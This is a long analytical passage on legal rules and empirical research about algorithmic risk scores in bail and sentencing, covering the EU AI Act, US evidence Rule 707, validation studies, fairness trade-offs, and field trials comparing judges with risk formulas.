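The EU's AI Act of 2024 goes further than the GDPR on predictions of crime. Since February 2025, its Article 5(1)(d) has banned AI systems that assess the risk of a person committing an offence based solely on profiling or on personality traits and characteristics. The preamble gives nationality, place of residence, level of debt and type of car as examples of such characteristics. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a criminal activity. This roughly separates forecasting a crime from detecting one. But because the ban covers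 only assessments based "solely" on these factors, a police force might avoid it by adding a little other information to a profile.

Tools that assess the risk of offending or reoffending on a broader basis are legal, but the Act classes them as high-risk when law enforcement authorities use them. Suppliers will have to test and document the system's accuracy, keep logs, and design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers should be aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's output when other available information should have changed the decision. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that an amending law passed in July moved the date to 2 December 2027. Police forces must already observe the ban, but most of the safeguards for permitted tools are not yet in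 force.

Virginia took a simpler approach in 2025. Its statute requires the responsible official to make every decision about pretrial release, prosecution, sentencing, probation and parole, with a human involved. Parties may challenge an AI tool's recommendation or prediction on any ground the law already allows. The statute bars a computer from releasing people from jail by itself, but it does not specify how much the official has to do, and "involvement" does not require much.

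The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), published on 9 October, similarly commits the judges of England and Wales to using AI "to support but not replace judicial decision-making". As quoted in Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026), the statement also bars AI tools from determining the outcome of a case. It requires the responsible judge to review, verify and approve every output used in judicial work, and the judge remains fully accountable for it.

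That duty suits some outputs much better than others. Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI, used ChatGPT to write part of a judgment in 2023. He defended this by saying that he already knew the answer and could recognise an acceptable one. A judge can likewise verify a summary by comparing it with the documents. Checking a predicted 40% chance of reoffending is a different and larger task, because reading the prediction carefully cannot verify it. The judge would have to check that the inputs are right and ask how the tool has performed on similar people.

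### Does "not the sole basis" mean anything if the human nearly always agrees?

Suppose an agency's officials follow a system's recommendation in 970 of 1,000 cases. That figure alone does not establish that they are rubber-stamping the recommendations. If they would have reached the recommended result in 970 cases without seeing the score, the score may have changed nothing. If they would have reached it in only 750, the score changed at least 220 results.

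In those 220 cases, the result would have been different without the score. Yet the score was arguably not the sole basis for any of the decisions, provided the officials read the files and gave them some weight. Measuring the score's influence therefore requires a comparison with officials who decide without it, which the Dane County trial provides but statutes and judgments do not.

The legal standards could lead to different conclusions about this agency. It would probably meet Virginia's requirement of human involvement. Under the Loomis standard, a judge would have to ask in each case whether the score was determinative, relying heavily on the official's own explanation. The SCHUFA test fits the facts best, because near-automatic agreement persuaded the CJEU to treat a score as a decision. But even with that test, a court could not distinguish officials who defer to the score from officials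 who would have agreed with it anyway.

Agreement as high as 97% may be appropriate if the system predicts better than the officials do and they seldom know a decisive fact that it lacks. The officials' role is then to notice the exceptional fact, hear the affected person's objections, and answer for the result.

If a prediction is not to be the sole basis for a decision, the official needs the authority to depart from it, the relevant information, and enough time to use that information. In guidelines adopted in 2018, EU data protection authorities similarly interpreted Article 22 of the GDPR as requiring more than token oversight, by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. A caseworker who has to clear 120 files in a six-hour day has three minutes for each, so she may hardly ever learn of a reason to depart from a recommendation, even if she has full legal power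 to do so. An agency could strengthen the "not the sole basis" rule by recording how long officials spend on cases, how often they override the system, and what happens to people who bring new facts.

### How a US court tests whether expert evidence is credible

The rules so far mostly limit a prediction's power. American courts also have a test of whether technical evidence deserves to be heard at all. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party that calls an expert must show that it is more likely than not that the testimony meets four requirements:

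1. The expert's knowledge will help the judge or jury to understand the evidence or decide a fact.
2. The testimony rests on sufficient facts or data.
3. It is the product of reliable principles and methods.
4. The opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case.

The judge applies this test before a jury hears the evidence. The judge typically asks whether anyone has tested the method, how often it is wrong, and whether other specialists accept it. A method that performs well on average still fails the test if it does not fit the case.

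Rule 702 was written for witnesses, and it is unclear whether it applies to machine output introduced without an expert. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) gives the example of a facial recognition match that a party introduces through someone who only ran the program. The rule would apply if an expert had used the match to form an opinion. The rules against hearsay probably do not help, since their remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program. Other rules require proof that the output is authentic, but this is a much lower standard than reliability. A party with a doubtful system might therefore face less scrutiny if it does not call an expert.

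### Proposed Rule 707

The advisory committee, which drafts changes to the federal evidence rules, published a proposed Rule 707 in August 2025 to close this gap. Under the proposal, "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert would have to meet the four requirements of Rule 702 if the same evidence would count as expert testimony coming from a witness. The committee held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026).

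Some commentators thought the proposal premature because they saw no problem to solve yet. Others, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, disagreed. In Furman's summary, they argued that such evidence already reaches courts without experts, especially in criminal cases. This possibility is the more worrying one, since a defendant convicted on unreliable output would gain little from a later rule.

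Most commentators found the term "machine-generated" too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, objected that, read literally, it would cover a computer printout (WLF, 2026). That overstates the problem, because the draft applied only to output that would count as expert testimony if it came from a human, and a printed list of phone calls usually would not. But lawyers would still have argued about which output met that test.

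WLF's *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) also warned that the rule would let in more unreliable testimony, not less. The warning has some merit, because a rule that sets conditions for using machine output without an expert also confirms that a party may try to do so. Other critics wanted an expert in every case, while their opponents replied that good validation tests might be enough. One submission in the U.S. Courts packet for the January 2026 hearing argued that the committee should write standards specifically for machines instead of borrowing the vocabulary of human expertise. Furman notes a drawback to this approach, which is that the same output would face one set of rules with an expert and another without.

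The committee revised the text in May 2026. The new draft covers "artificial intelligence" and repeats the four requirements in full. It "ordinarily requires the proponent to provide an expert" to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, and allows other proof only in exceptional circumstances. The proponent must also give the other side reasonable notice. The draft defines AI to include any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans, so it could well cover a simple risk formula run on a computer.

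An accompanying note suggests that judges examine whether the training data represents the relevant population, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, whether independent evaluators have had access to it, and whether the opposing party knows enough about how it works. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the result. The party offering it can overcome this by calling an expert to show how developers trained the system and that validation studies found a low error rate. A low error rate could therefore make an output that nobody can explain admissible in an American court, but it would not give the person the explanation that EU law requires under the Dun & Bradstreet ruling.

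The committee told its parent committee in June that it wanted technology experts to examine the revised draft at a conference, and it did not ask for the draft to be published before then. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) gave the conference date as 15 October, and LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* described the conference's purpose as deciding whether the rule was needed and, if so, how to write it. Rule 707 remains a draft, and the revised version needs another round of public comment. On the usual timetable, even a text published in August 2027 could not take effect before December 2029.

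### Putting Loomis's scores through Rule 702

Loomis argued that COMPAS would fail the federal test for expert evidence. The Wisconsin Supreme Court did not decide this, because the state's rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing. The federal rules of evidence also do not apply at sentencing or bail hearings. Courts mainly use risk scores in these proceedings, so usually nobody has to show that the scores are reliable.

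The table shows how his scores would have fared, based on the information in the court's opinion. It assumes the question was whether he was likely to reoffend if he received probation.

| Requirement | For admitting the scores | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Helps to decide the question | The chance of reoffending bears directly on probation | Pretrial risk is irrelevant once the case has reached sentencing |
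| Sufficient facts or data | Loomis could check 21 answers about his record | The comparison sample was national |
| Reliable method | New York found the reoffending scale satisfactory, and a 2010 California study found that it met the conventional standard | In California, the violence scale did not meet that standard, and the weights were secret |
| Reliable application to this case | Both sides could argue that other facts made the scores wrong | Nobody had validated the tool in Wisconsin |

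A judge applying the test strictly would have to assess the three scores separately. The judge should exclude the pretrial score, although the prosecutor had relied on it. The judge should probably exclude the violence score too, unless the state could produce better evidence than the California study. The state could reasonably defend the method behind the general reoffending score, but it would still have to show that results from New York and California applied to Wisconsin. Without a local study, an expert would need some other reason to think the populations were similar enough.

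Wisconsin's corrections department chose COMPAS as its statewide tool in 2012, four years before the ruling, so the state could have begun comparing scores with later offences. Rule 702 would have given prosecutors a strong reason to ask for that comparison. Instead, the warnings required after Loomis's appeal inform the sentencing judge that nobody has validated the tool on people like the defendant, and she has to guess how much, if at all, to discount a score of 9.

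## Studies of past records: how accurate risk scores are and whether they beat judges

Before Wisconsin's courts used COMPAS at sentencing, nobody had compared its scores with what people in Wisconsin later did. Researchers call this comparison a validation study. They follow people who already have scores through court and police records for a year or more, and count how many at each score missed court or were arrested again. These studies cover thousands of people at little cost, and they are the main evidence on whether a risk score can be trusted.

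### How accurate the tools are

Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues (2021), in *Predictive validity of pretrial risk assessments*, reviewed 11 studies of six pretrial tools, including COMPAS and the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), and found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. Fazel, Burghart and colleagues (2022), in *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing*, found 36 studies of these tools, with almost 600,000 participants in total. They relied mainly on the 16 studies that each had more than 500 participants and no author who had helped to develop the tool, where AUCs ranged from 0.57 to 0.75.

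Desmarais and her co-authors call the validity of the pretrial tools "good to excellent", while Fazel's team rates the sentencing tools "poor to moderate", even though the two teams' figures are similar. If a tool with an AUC of 0.70 scores one defendant who will miss court and one who won't, it gives the first a higher risk score seven times out of ten, compared with five times out of ten for guessing.

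Suppose 200 of 1,000 defendants would miss court, and the court flags the 200 with the highest scores. The table shows how many of those flags would be right, assuming that the scores form two bell curves of equal width, one for people who attend and one for people who don't.

| AUC | Flagged and would miss court | Flagged but would attend |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (guessing) | 40 | 160 |
| 0.57 | 52 | 148 |
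| 0.70 | 78 | 122 |
| 0.75 | 89 | 111 |
| 0.95 | 154 | 46 |

At 0.70, the tool finds almost twice as many future absentees as guessing would, which helps a county decide whom to phone before a hearing. But few people would call it highly accurate, because three in five of the people it flags would have come to court anyway, and it misses 122 of the 200 who stay away.

Rare outcomes are even harder to predict. In the US cities and counties covered by CUNY ISLG's *Tracking Real-Life Cases, Data Shows Reforms Reduced Jail Populations without Spiking Crime*, only about 2% of people released before trial returned to jail on a new violent charge within six months. On the same assumptions, if a tool with an AUC of 0.73 flagged the riskiest 100 of 1,000 people, it would flag about 7 of the 20 who go on to face a violent charge, and 93 people who don't. Desmarais, Monahan and Austin (2021), in *The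 Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*, reply to critics that tools predict violence much better than chance even at such low rates. That is true in this example, since 100 people picked at random would include about 2 of the 20, but it is a weak basis for jailing the 93 who would not face a violent charge.

Calibration matters at least as much to a court that acts when a person's risk is above some level, yet only two of the 36 sentencing studies reported it. Both tested Static-99, a tool for predicting sexual reoffending. In one, the tool predicted 1.9 times as many reoffenders as there were. If a tool exaggerated every risk by that much, a person with a stated risk of 50% would have an actual risk of about 26%. In the other study, Static-99 predicted 1.3 times as many reoffenders as there were, but the excess could have been due to chance.

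Fazel and colleagues judged that 14 of the 16 large independent studies had a high risk of bias. In ten, researchers could see only one state's records, so someone who moved away and reoffended could be counted as not having reoffended. The checklist they used to judge bias comes from medicine, and they concede that it may be too strict for research on crime. Small studies and studies by a tool's own developers tended to report higher AUCs, so a county should be wary of buying a tool based on its vendor's figures.

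### Using arrests to measure crime

Many validation studies count people as reoffenders if police arrest them again. Suppose 1,000 people return from jail to each of two districts, and 300 in each commit a crime. Police catch half of the offenders in one district and a quarter in the other, so the rearrest rates are 15% and 7.5%. A system trained on these records will rate people in the heavily policed district as twice as risky. A validation study that measures reoffending by rearrest will find the system well calibrated.

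One alternative is to count only convictions, as *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts using a national database* (2025) does. This excludes most people whom police arrested wrongly, but it also misses every crime that went undetected or never led to a conviction. It cannot fully correct for uneven policing, because courts mostly convict people whom police have caught.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi trust studies of missed court dates more, because court staff record who turns up regardless of where police patrol. The best evidence is therefore about whether people return to court, not whether they are dangerous.

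### People whose outcomes nobody sees

Court records cannot show whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court if released. Researchers call this the *selective labels problem*. It matters mainly because judges also see the defendant, and may decide whom to jail based on things the file doesn't record.

Suppose 100 defendants have identical files and therefore the same score. The judge talks to each of them and jails the 40 who seem least likely to return to court.

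| | Released | Jailed | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Would miss court if free | 9 | 20 | 29 |
| Share who would miss court | 15% | 50% | 29% |
| Outcome appears in the records | Yes | No | Only for 60 |

A researcher who has only the records will conclude that people with this file miss court 15% of the time. If the county then releases all 100, it will expect 15 missed hearings and get 29. Because the records lack outcomes for the people the judge detained, they make people with this file look less risky than they are and hide the judge's skill in choosing whom to release.

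If she had picked the 40 at random, the 15% would have been about right for everybody and her interviews would have been useless. The records would look the same either way, so no amount of data from this one judge could show whether she is good at her job.

### Using lenient judges to fill the gap

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) partly addressed this problem using data on hundreds of thousands of bail decisions in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Within a given courtroom and shift, chance largely determined which judge a defendant saw, so judges saw similar mixes of defendants, but some released far more than others.

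An invented pair of judges shows how this helps:

1. Each judge sees 1,000 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, and 130 of them miss court. The strict judge releases 700, and 70 miss court.
2. If the lenient judge would also have released everyone the strict judge did, the 200 additional releases led to 60 additional missed hearings. This suggests that 30% of those 200 people missed court, which the strict judge's own records could never show.
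3. An algorithm now picks 200 of the lenient judge's 900 releases to jail. Researchers know what all 900 did, so they can simply count. If 75 of the 200 had missed court, 55 missed hearings remain. The strict judge jailed just as many people and had 70.
4. Nobody knows what the 100 people jailed even by the lenient judge would have done. Researchers have to try a range of assumptions about them and see whether the result holds.

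In simulations for New York, an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% with no change in jailing, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that "crime" in this study mainly means failing to appear in court, so the 24.7% reduction is less dramatic than it sounds. Violent crime would also fall, and racial disparities could shrink at the same time.

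The judges seem to have given too much weight to the current charge. They often released high-risk people who faced a minor charge, and treated low-risk people as dangerous if the charge was serious. Strict judges jailed additional people from across the range of predicted risk, rather than concentrating on the riskiest defendants. Even a model trained to imitate the judges' decisions did better than the judges, probably because it copied their usual policy without their day-to-day inconsistency.

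These gains are simulated, and the algorithm did not affect whether anyone in New York was jailed. The simulations assume that the algorithm makes the final decision, whereas courts normally let judges overrule a tool. A city could have the full reduction in crime, the full reduction in jailing, or some of each, but not both in full. New York also changed its bail law in 2019, so its judges may now make different mistakes.

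The choice of algorithm also matters. Kleinberg and colleagues used a complex model that combines many decision trees, while most courts use a short points formula. In Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the PSA's recommendations had a higher error rate than the decisions of unaided judges.

### Bad predictions or different priorities?

A judge who jails someone with a low risk score may have predicted badly, or she may have noticed something missing from the file or have a reason unrelated to risk. In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2024) devised a test for prediction mistakes that allows for most of these other explanations.

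Suppose a judge releases some defendants who have often missed court, and 40% of them miss it again. She also jails some defendants with clean records, and the outcomes of similar people who came before more lenient judges show that at most 25% of those she jailed would have missed court. If she cares equally about the two groups, no single risk threshold can explain both choices, because she accepts a 40% risk in one group and jails people over a lower risk in the other. Private information can't explain the choices either, because both rates describe the people she chose after using everything she knew.

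Applying this test to New York, Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of judges make systematic prediction mistakes. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) explain in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* that this figure refers to the 25 judges with the most cases. Five of the 25 fail if the test allows judges to treat defendants differently by race and age, and eight fail if it allows them to do so by race and by whether the charge is a felony. When they counted new arrests as well as missed hearings, at least 64% of the judges failed. All these figures are minimums, since a judge can predict badly and still pass.

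The judges who failed responded too little to differences in risk. All their largest mistakes involved defendants in the top or bottom fifth of predicted risk, and most involved Black defendants. Every judge passed in the middle of the range. This suggests that a tool would help these judges most with the clearest cases, perhaps the opposite of what people expect.

The test still depends on an assumption about what judges value. Suppose a judge is reluctant to jail people with certain family responsibilities, which the data do not record, and these people miss court more often. She might fail the test even though her predictions are excellent. Rambachan and Ludwig therefore say their result is evidence of mistakes only if their assumptions about judges' preferences are right.

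The researchers also simulated having an algorithm make the decisions of the judges who failed. This improved results under most of their assumptions about how harmful a needless detention is. The results of replacing all the judges were less clear and depended on how bad one thinks each kind of error is. The records therefore support automating some judges' decisions more strongly than automating every judge's.

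More recently, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 22,361 bail cases in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* When they matched similar cases, the same magistrate reached the same result 76% of the time, but two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time. One pair of magistrates disagreed in 94% of cases involving people aged 24 or younger. The study did not measure who predicted better, and two magistrates may disagree because they weigh errors differently. Even so, it is hard to justify a defendant's chance of release depending so heavily on which magistrate is on duty.

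Some decisions did not fit any reasonable model of the magistrate who made them. The researchers read a sample of the hearing records and traced every such decision in it to a data error, a charge in another county, or a detail that the magistrate mentioned but the database lacked. Some of those details may have been good reasons to override a statistical prediction, like the broken leg in Meehl's example.

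Studies comparing formulas with ordinary people have had mixed results. In one well-known experiment, volunteers who read short descriptions of defendants predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, but they were told after each guess whether it was right. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, people did considerably worse in experiments without this feedback, which judges rarely get.

### Why a tool cannot be fair in every sense

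Larson and colleagues examined COMPAS in Broward County, Florida, and found that its overall error rate was similar for Black and white defendants. But among people who were not rearrested, the tool had disproportionately labelled Black defendants high-risk, as the Center for Court Innovation's *Beyond The Algorithm* (2019) explains. Desmarais, Monahan and Austin cite several studies that call this analysis flawed and misleading. Some of the disagreement would remain even with perfect data, because two reasonable definitions of fairness conflict.

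One definition of fairness requires equal precision, meaning that the same share of people labeled high-risk reoffend in each group. The other requires equal error rates, meaning that people who won't reoffend are equally likely to be wrongly labeled high-risk in either group, and people who will reoffend are equally likely to be missed. Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 people each, and police will rearrest 500 people in group A and 200 in group B.

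| | Group A | Group B with A's error rates | Group B with A's precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and rearrested | 350 | 140 | 140 |
| Flagged but not rearrested | 100 | 160 | 40 |
| Precision | 78% | 47% | 78% |
| Share of harmless people flagged | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| Share of reoffenders missed | 30% | 30% | 30% |

If a risk score has the same error rates in both groups, its flags are right 78% of the time in group A and 47% in group B. If its flags are instead right equally often in both groups, a harmless person in group A is four times as likely to be wrongly flagged as one in group B.

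Better design cannot remove this conflict. Let p be a group's base rate, s the share of reoffenders that the tool flags, and f the share of harmless people that it flags. The ratio of correct flags to false alarms is then

(s / f) × p / (1 − p).

Precision depends only on this ratio. If two groups have the same s and f but different base rates, their ratios differ, and so does their precision. The exceptions are a tool with no false alarms, such as a perfect predictor, and a tool that never catches anyone.

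The same arithmetic applies to judges, who also make errors about groups with different rearrest rates. Which definition should take priority depends partly on what a flag leads to. If it leads to jail, unequal false alarms mean that the court's mistakes fall mainly on harmless people in one group. If it leads to an offer of help, a false alarm does much less harm, and a court with few counsellors may care more about precision.

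The base rates may also be wrong. If police patrol group A's neighbourhoods more heavily, part of the gap between 500 and 200 reflects where officers were, and a tool that predicts rearrest with equal precision for both groups could predict crime with unequal precision. Desmarais and colleagues found that pretrial tools usually predict about equally well across racial groups, with three comparisons showing lower accuracy for defendants of colour, but this does not rule out unequal precision for crime.

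### Would newer models predict better?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, who reviewed research published up to 2025, call the evidence mixed on whether complex models predict crime better than simple ones. They suggest that a typical file contains only a few facts, such as age, past convictions, pending charges and employment, which leaves few hidden patterns for a complex model to find. Machine learning has a larger advantage with text, audio and video.

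A newer model might therefore do better if it could also read police reports and interview transcripts, provided it learned to ignore the irrelevant details that distract judges. In Harris County, simply adding charges from other counties to the database would give both magistrates and models useful information they now lack.

Whether someone comes to court also depends partly on events after the prediction, such as a car breaking down or an employer changing a shift. Suppose half of all defendants have a 10% chance of missing court, the other half have a 30% chance, and the rest is luck. A system that gave every person's exact chance would be perfectly calibrated, but its AUC would be only 0.66, because most people in the riskier half turn up and some in the safer half don't.

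The information available to a tool limits how accurate its predictions can be, however well that information is analysed. An AUC of 0.70 may therefore mean that a tool is crude, or that it is already close to the best anyone could do with the information. A government could raise the limit by collecting more, such as people's messages and movements, but that would mean more surveillance.

### The case against deciding by individual prediction

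Some critics think that governments should not make decisions about people in this way unless someone can show that a particular system is justified. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, use the term *predictive optimization* for systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then base a decision about that person on the prediction. They raise seven objections:

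- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision, because it does not show which intervention would work.
- Developers cannot measure what the institution really cares about, so they predict a substitute.
- The people in the training data differ from the people the system will assess.
- Nobody can predict social outcomes accurately, with or without machine learning.
- The system works better for some groups than others, and changing the algorithm cannot fix this.
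- A proper right to challenge decisions uses up the time and money that automation was supposed to save.
- People change their behaviour to get a better score.

They examined eight real systems and found at least partial evidence for every objection in each one. They conclude that such systems should be presumed illegitimate. They argue that civil society currently has to show that a system is harmful, and that developers should instead have to show that it is not.

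The main illustration is an imaginary state that replaces the minimum driving age with a prediction of each applicant's accident risk. Accidents fall at first. But the model gives better scores to applicants from wealthy neighbourhoods, so families move there to improve their children's scores, and rejected teenagers cannot find out why they were turned down. Parents can no longer plan when to buy a car. An age limit is a much cruder predictor of accidents, but everyone can understand it and plan around it.

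Desmarais, Monahan and Austin answer a similar criticism of pretrial tools by asking what would replace them. They argue that judges have to assess risk anyway, usually within a few minutes, so the tools should be compared with judges' unaided judgment rather than with perfection. They add that a biased formula is easier to correct than a biased judge. Their reply is strong where judges have wide discretion and a local study shows that the tool predicts better than they do. It is weaker where a simple rule, such as automatic release for everyone charged with a minor offence, could replace both the tool and the judge's assessment.

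Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues dispute the objection about interventions, arguing that many policy decisions need only a forecast. Their example is deciding whether to carry an umbrella, which does not affect the rain. Wang and colleagues say that they have not found a single real case in which cause and effect could be ignored. Bail is more like the umbrella example than Wang and colleagues allow if the only options are jail and release, but not if a court can also offer reminders or free transport.

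Some of the seven objections would not apply to a near-perfect predictor. Its existence would disprove the claim that nobody can predict social outcomes, and it would greatly reduce the differences between groups. If it flagged 99% of future reoffenders and only 1% of everyone else, its precision in the two groups above would be 99% and 96%, compared with 78% and 47% for the cruder tool with equal error rates.

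Near-perfect accuracy in one county would not show that a risk-scoring system works in another, or that it will still work after the law changes. Even if the system stayed accurate, people might move house or change schools to try to improve their scores. Greater accuracy would leave fewer mistakes to challenge, but a system that was wrong about 1% of 100,000 people would still misjudge 1,000, and each of them would need a way to prove the mistake.

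Accuracy does not answer the objections about interventions and substitutes. A system trained on arrests, for example, could predict almost perfectly whom the police will arrest, but its predictions would reproduce any bias in how the police choose.

Success would also make the system harder to check. If a court jails everyone the system flags, none of them can prove the flag wrong by turning up for the hearing. The false-alarm rate could rise from 1% to 30% without any change in the court's records. To detect this, the court would have to keep releasing some of the people flagged, preferably chosen at random, and count how many turn up.

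## Field studies of judges and caseworkers who receive machine advice

Researchers can use past records to measure how well a tool predicts, but not to learn what judges would have decided without its advice. Kleinberg's simulations for New York did not address this question because the algorithm decided every case. To answer it, researchers have to give judges the advice in some cases and withhold it in others, or find a court where this happened by accident.

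### The Dane County trial

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, researchers randomly split first hearings in Dane County into two halves. In one half, the judge and the lawyers on both sides received the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) report, and in the other, nobody did. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial.

A decision counts as correct if the judge chose cash bail for someone who would be arrested again on a signature bond, or a signature bond for someone who would not. Nobody knows what the people who got cash bail would have done on a signature bond, so the judge's error rate is unknown. The trial can still show whether the report changed that rate. Here is an invented example with 1,000 defendants in each half of the trial.

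| | Without the report | With the report |
|---|---|---|
| Given a signature bond | 600 | 560 |
| Of these, arrested again | 120 | 105 |
| Of these, not arrested again | 480 | 455 |

Because the defendants were divided at random, both halves should contain about the same number of harmless people. If 25 fewer harmless people received a signature bond when the judge had the report, 25 more must have received cash bail needlessly. The report also prevented 15 releases that would have ended in arrest, so the judge made ten more errors with it than without it.

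In the real data, the report made no significant difference to either kind of error or to the total. The judge's decisions differed from the PSA's recommendations in slightly more than 30% of cases. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, so most of the agreement would have occurred without the tool. When the two differed, the PSA's recommendation was usually harsher than the judge's decision. There was no clear sign that the judge overrode the tool in the right cases.

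The PSA never decided a case by itself, so the researchers could only estimate a range for how well it would have done. Following every recommendation would have imposed needless cash bail on more people, with no clear reduction in releases that ended in arrest. The judge did clearly better than the tool if a needless bail is considered at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that ends in arrest. At a ratio of 1.78, bail is justified only when the risk of arrest is above 64%. At lower ratios the comparison is inconclusive, and the tool was not clearly better at any ratio the researchers tried.

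They also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, and asked it to choose between bail and release. Llama 3 would also have imposed needless bail more often than the judge in every group of defendants they examined. Current models are far more capable, but the same few inputs would limit them too.

Both comparisons test the threshold as well as the predictions. With the same predictions, a more lenient threshold would have led to unnecessary bail in fewer cases.

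### Why the decisions changed and the outcomes did not

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarises the final results for the county. The PSA report influenced decisions. Among defendants with a new-arrest score of 5 out of 6, 45% received a signature bond when the report was available, compared with 58% when it was not. Most of those who missed out on a signature bond because of the report had to pay bail of $500 or less. But the reports did not significantly change rearrests, missed hearings, days in jail or racial disparities. Among all defendants, 28% of the half with reports were arrested again, compared with 27% of the other half.

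The researchers' best guess is that there were two problems. In Dane County, people with high scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than people with low scores, so the scores gave judges little information. The judge's bail decision also seemed to make no difference to whether about 95% of defendants were arrested again.

If the report changes the decision for 60 of 1,000 defendants, and 5% of those 60 respond to bail, the report can affect the behaviour of three people. A trial of this size would not detect that. Better predictions of risk would not help much, because many of the riskiest people would be arrested again even on bail. The definition of a correct decision is also weak, because it counts imposing bail as correct even when the person will be arrested either way.

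### What a trial with one judge can show

Only one judge took part in the version of the trial that Raji and Liu (2025) examine in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*. The nearly 1,900 cases are enough to measure that judge's response quite precisely, but they can't show how much judges differ.

Raji and Liu mainly object to the trial's design, in which the judge saw the report only when the case number was even. People who make many similar decisions like to be consistent, so a judge who has to decide without the scores half the time may ignore them the other half too. If a judge starts to follow a tool only after seeing it in at least 60% of cases, a trial that shows it in 50% will find no effect, but a county that then adopts it in every case will see a large one. The judge might also become less responsive after seeing too many high-risk flags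 or too many mistakes.

A judge might instead learn from the scores which facts matter and apply the lesson to the odd-numbered cases, which have no scores. Decisions in the two halves would then look more alike. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests to reduce the influence of one case on another, but a judge could still form habits. A better design would show different judges the scores in different shares of their cases, but it would require many more judges.

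### Sixty-two judges in one city

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 62 judges and 37,855 bail cases in a large mid-Atlantic US city. Every judge saw recommendations from a points formula that the city had built and tested on its own defendants. The formula recommended detention for the riskiest 16% and release for everyone else. Judges overrode 12% of the release recommendations and 54% of the detention recommendations, or 18% overall.

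They were not ignoring it, since the release rate fell by nearly 14 points at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detention. To find out whether the overrides helped, the researchers compared each judge with the formula at the same release rate:

1. Suppose a judge releases 800 of 1,000 defendants, and 136 of them (17%) miss court or are arrested.
2. The formula would release the 800 with the lowest scores. The judge jailed some of these people, so the researchers use the cases of more lenient judges to estimate what they would have done, much as Kleinberg and colleagues did in New York.
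3. If the estimate is 112 people (14%), the judge's choices have led to 24 additional failures without releasing anyone extra.

A judge who differs from the formula only in being more lenient does no worse in this comparison, because both release the same number of people. This is an important difference from the Dane County analysis, where the tool's harsh threshold counted against it.

About 90% of the judges did worse than the formula. On average, 2.4 percentage points more of the people they released missed court or were arrested than under the formula. An estimated 69% did worse than someone releasing the same number of people at random, though that figure has a wide margin of error. The results were similar when the researchers counted only violent arrests or weighted offences by their cost to society, so a focus on the worst crimes probably doesn't explain the judges' poor results.

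These experienced judges seem to have done worse than chance by detaining people who were safer than those they released. Of the people they released, 15.9% missed court or were arrested. The researchers estimate that this figure would have been only 14.7% if the city had released everyone. Since judges released 83% of defendants, these figures imply that only about 9% of the people they detained would have missed court or been arrested. The 9% is very uncertain, and would be about 15% if the estimate for everyone were one point higher.

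Releasing everyone would lower the rate of missed hearings and arrests among released people, but more people would be free, so the total would rise from about 13 to about 15 per 100 defendants.

The setting was also unusually unfavourable to human judgment. Judges generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes, with the defendant appearing by video from jail. They had little chance to discover a decisive fact like the one in Meehl's broken-leg example. Judges with longer hearings might make better overrides.

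### What the better judges did differently

The remaining 10% of judges did better than the formula. They overrode it at least as often as their colleagues did, and they treated its inputs, such as past arrests, in much the same way. The researchers used those inputs to train one model to imitate the better judges and another to imitate the rest, and the two models performed almost equally well. The better judges outperformed the model that imitated them, while the other judges did worse than theirs. The difference between the two groups must therefore lie mostly in how they used information that the formula lacked.

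The weaker judges were more likely to detain people who had no telephone or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted failure particularly well. They were also more likely to release people charged with violence against an adult, or people about whom court staff had noted an additional danger, and these facts did predict failure. Among the 28 judges who answered a survey, the better ones put more weight on mental health, addiction and money, and less on race.

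The weaker and better judges also reacted differently after hearing the case of someone accused of committing a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, which another judge had usually granted. Over their next four shifts, the weaker judges' release rate in unrelated cases fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate hardly changed.

Years of experience, political party and having a law degree did not predict whether a judge was among the better ones. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in that group.

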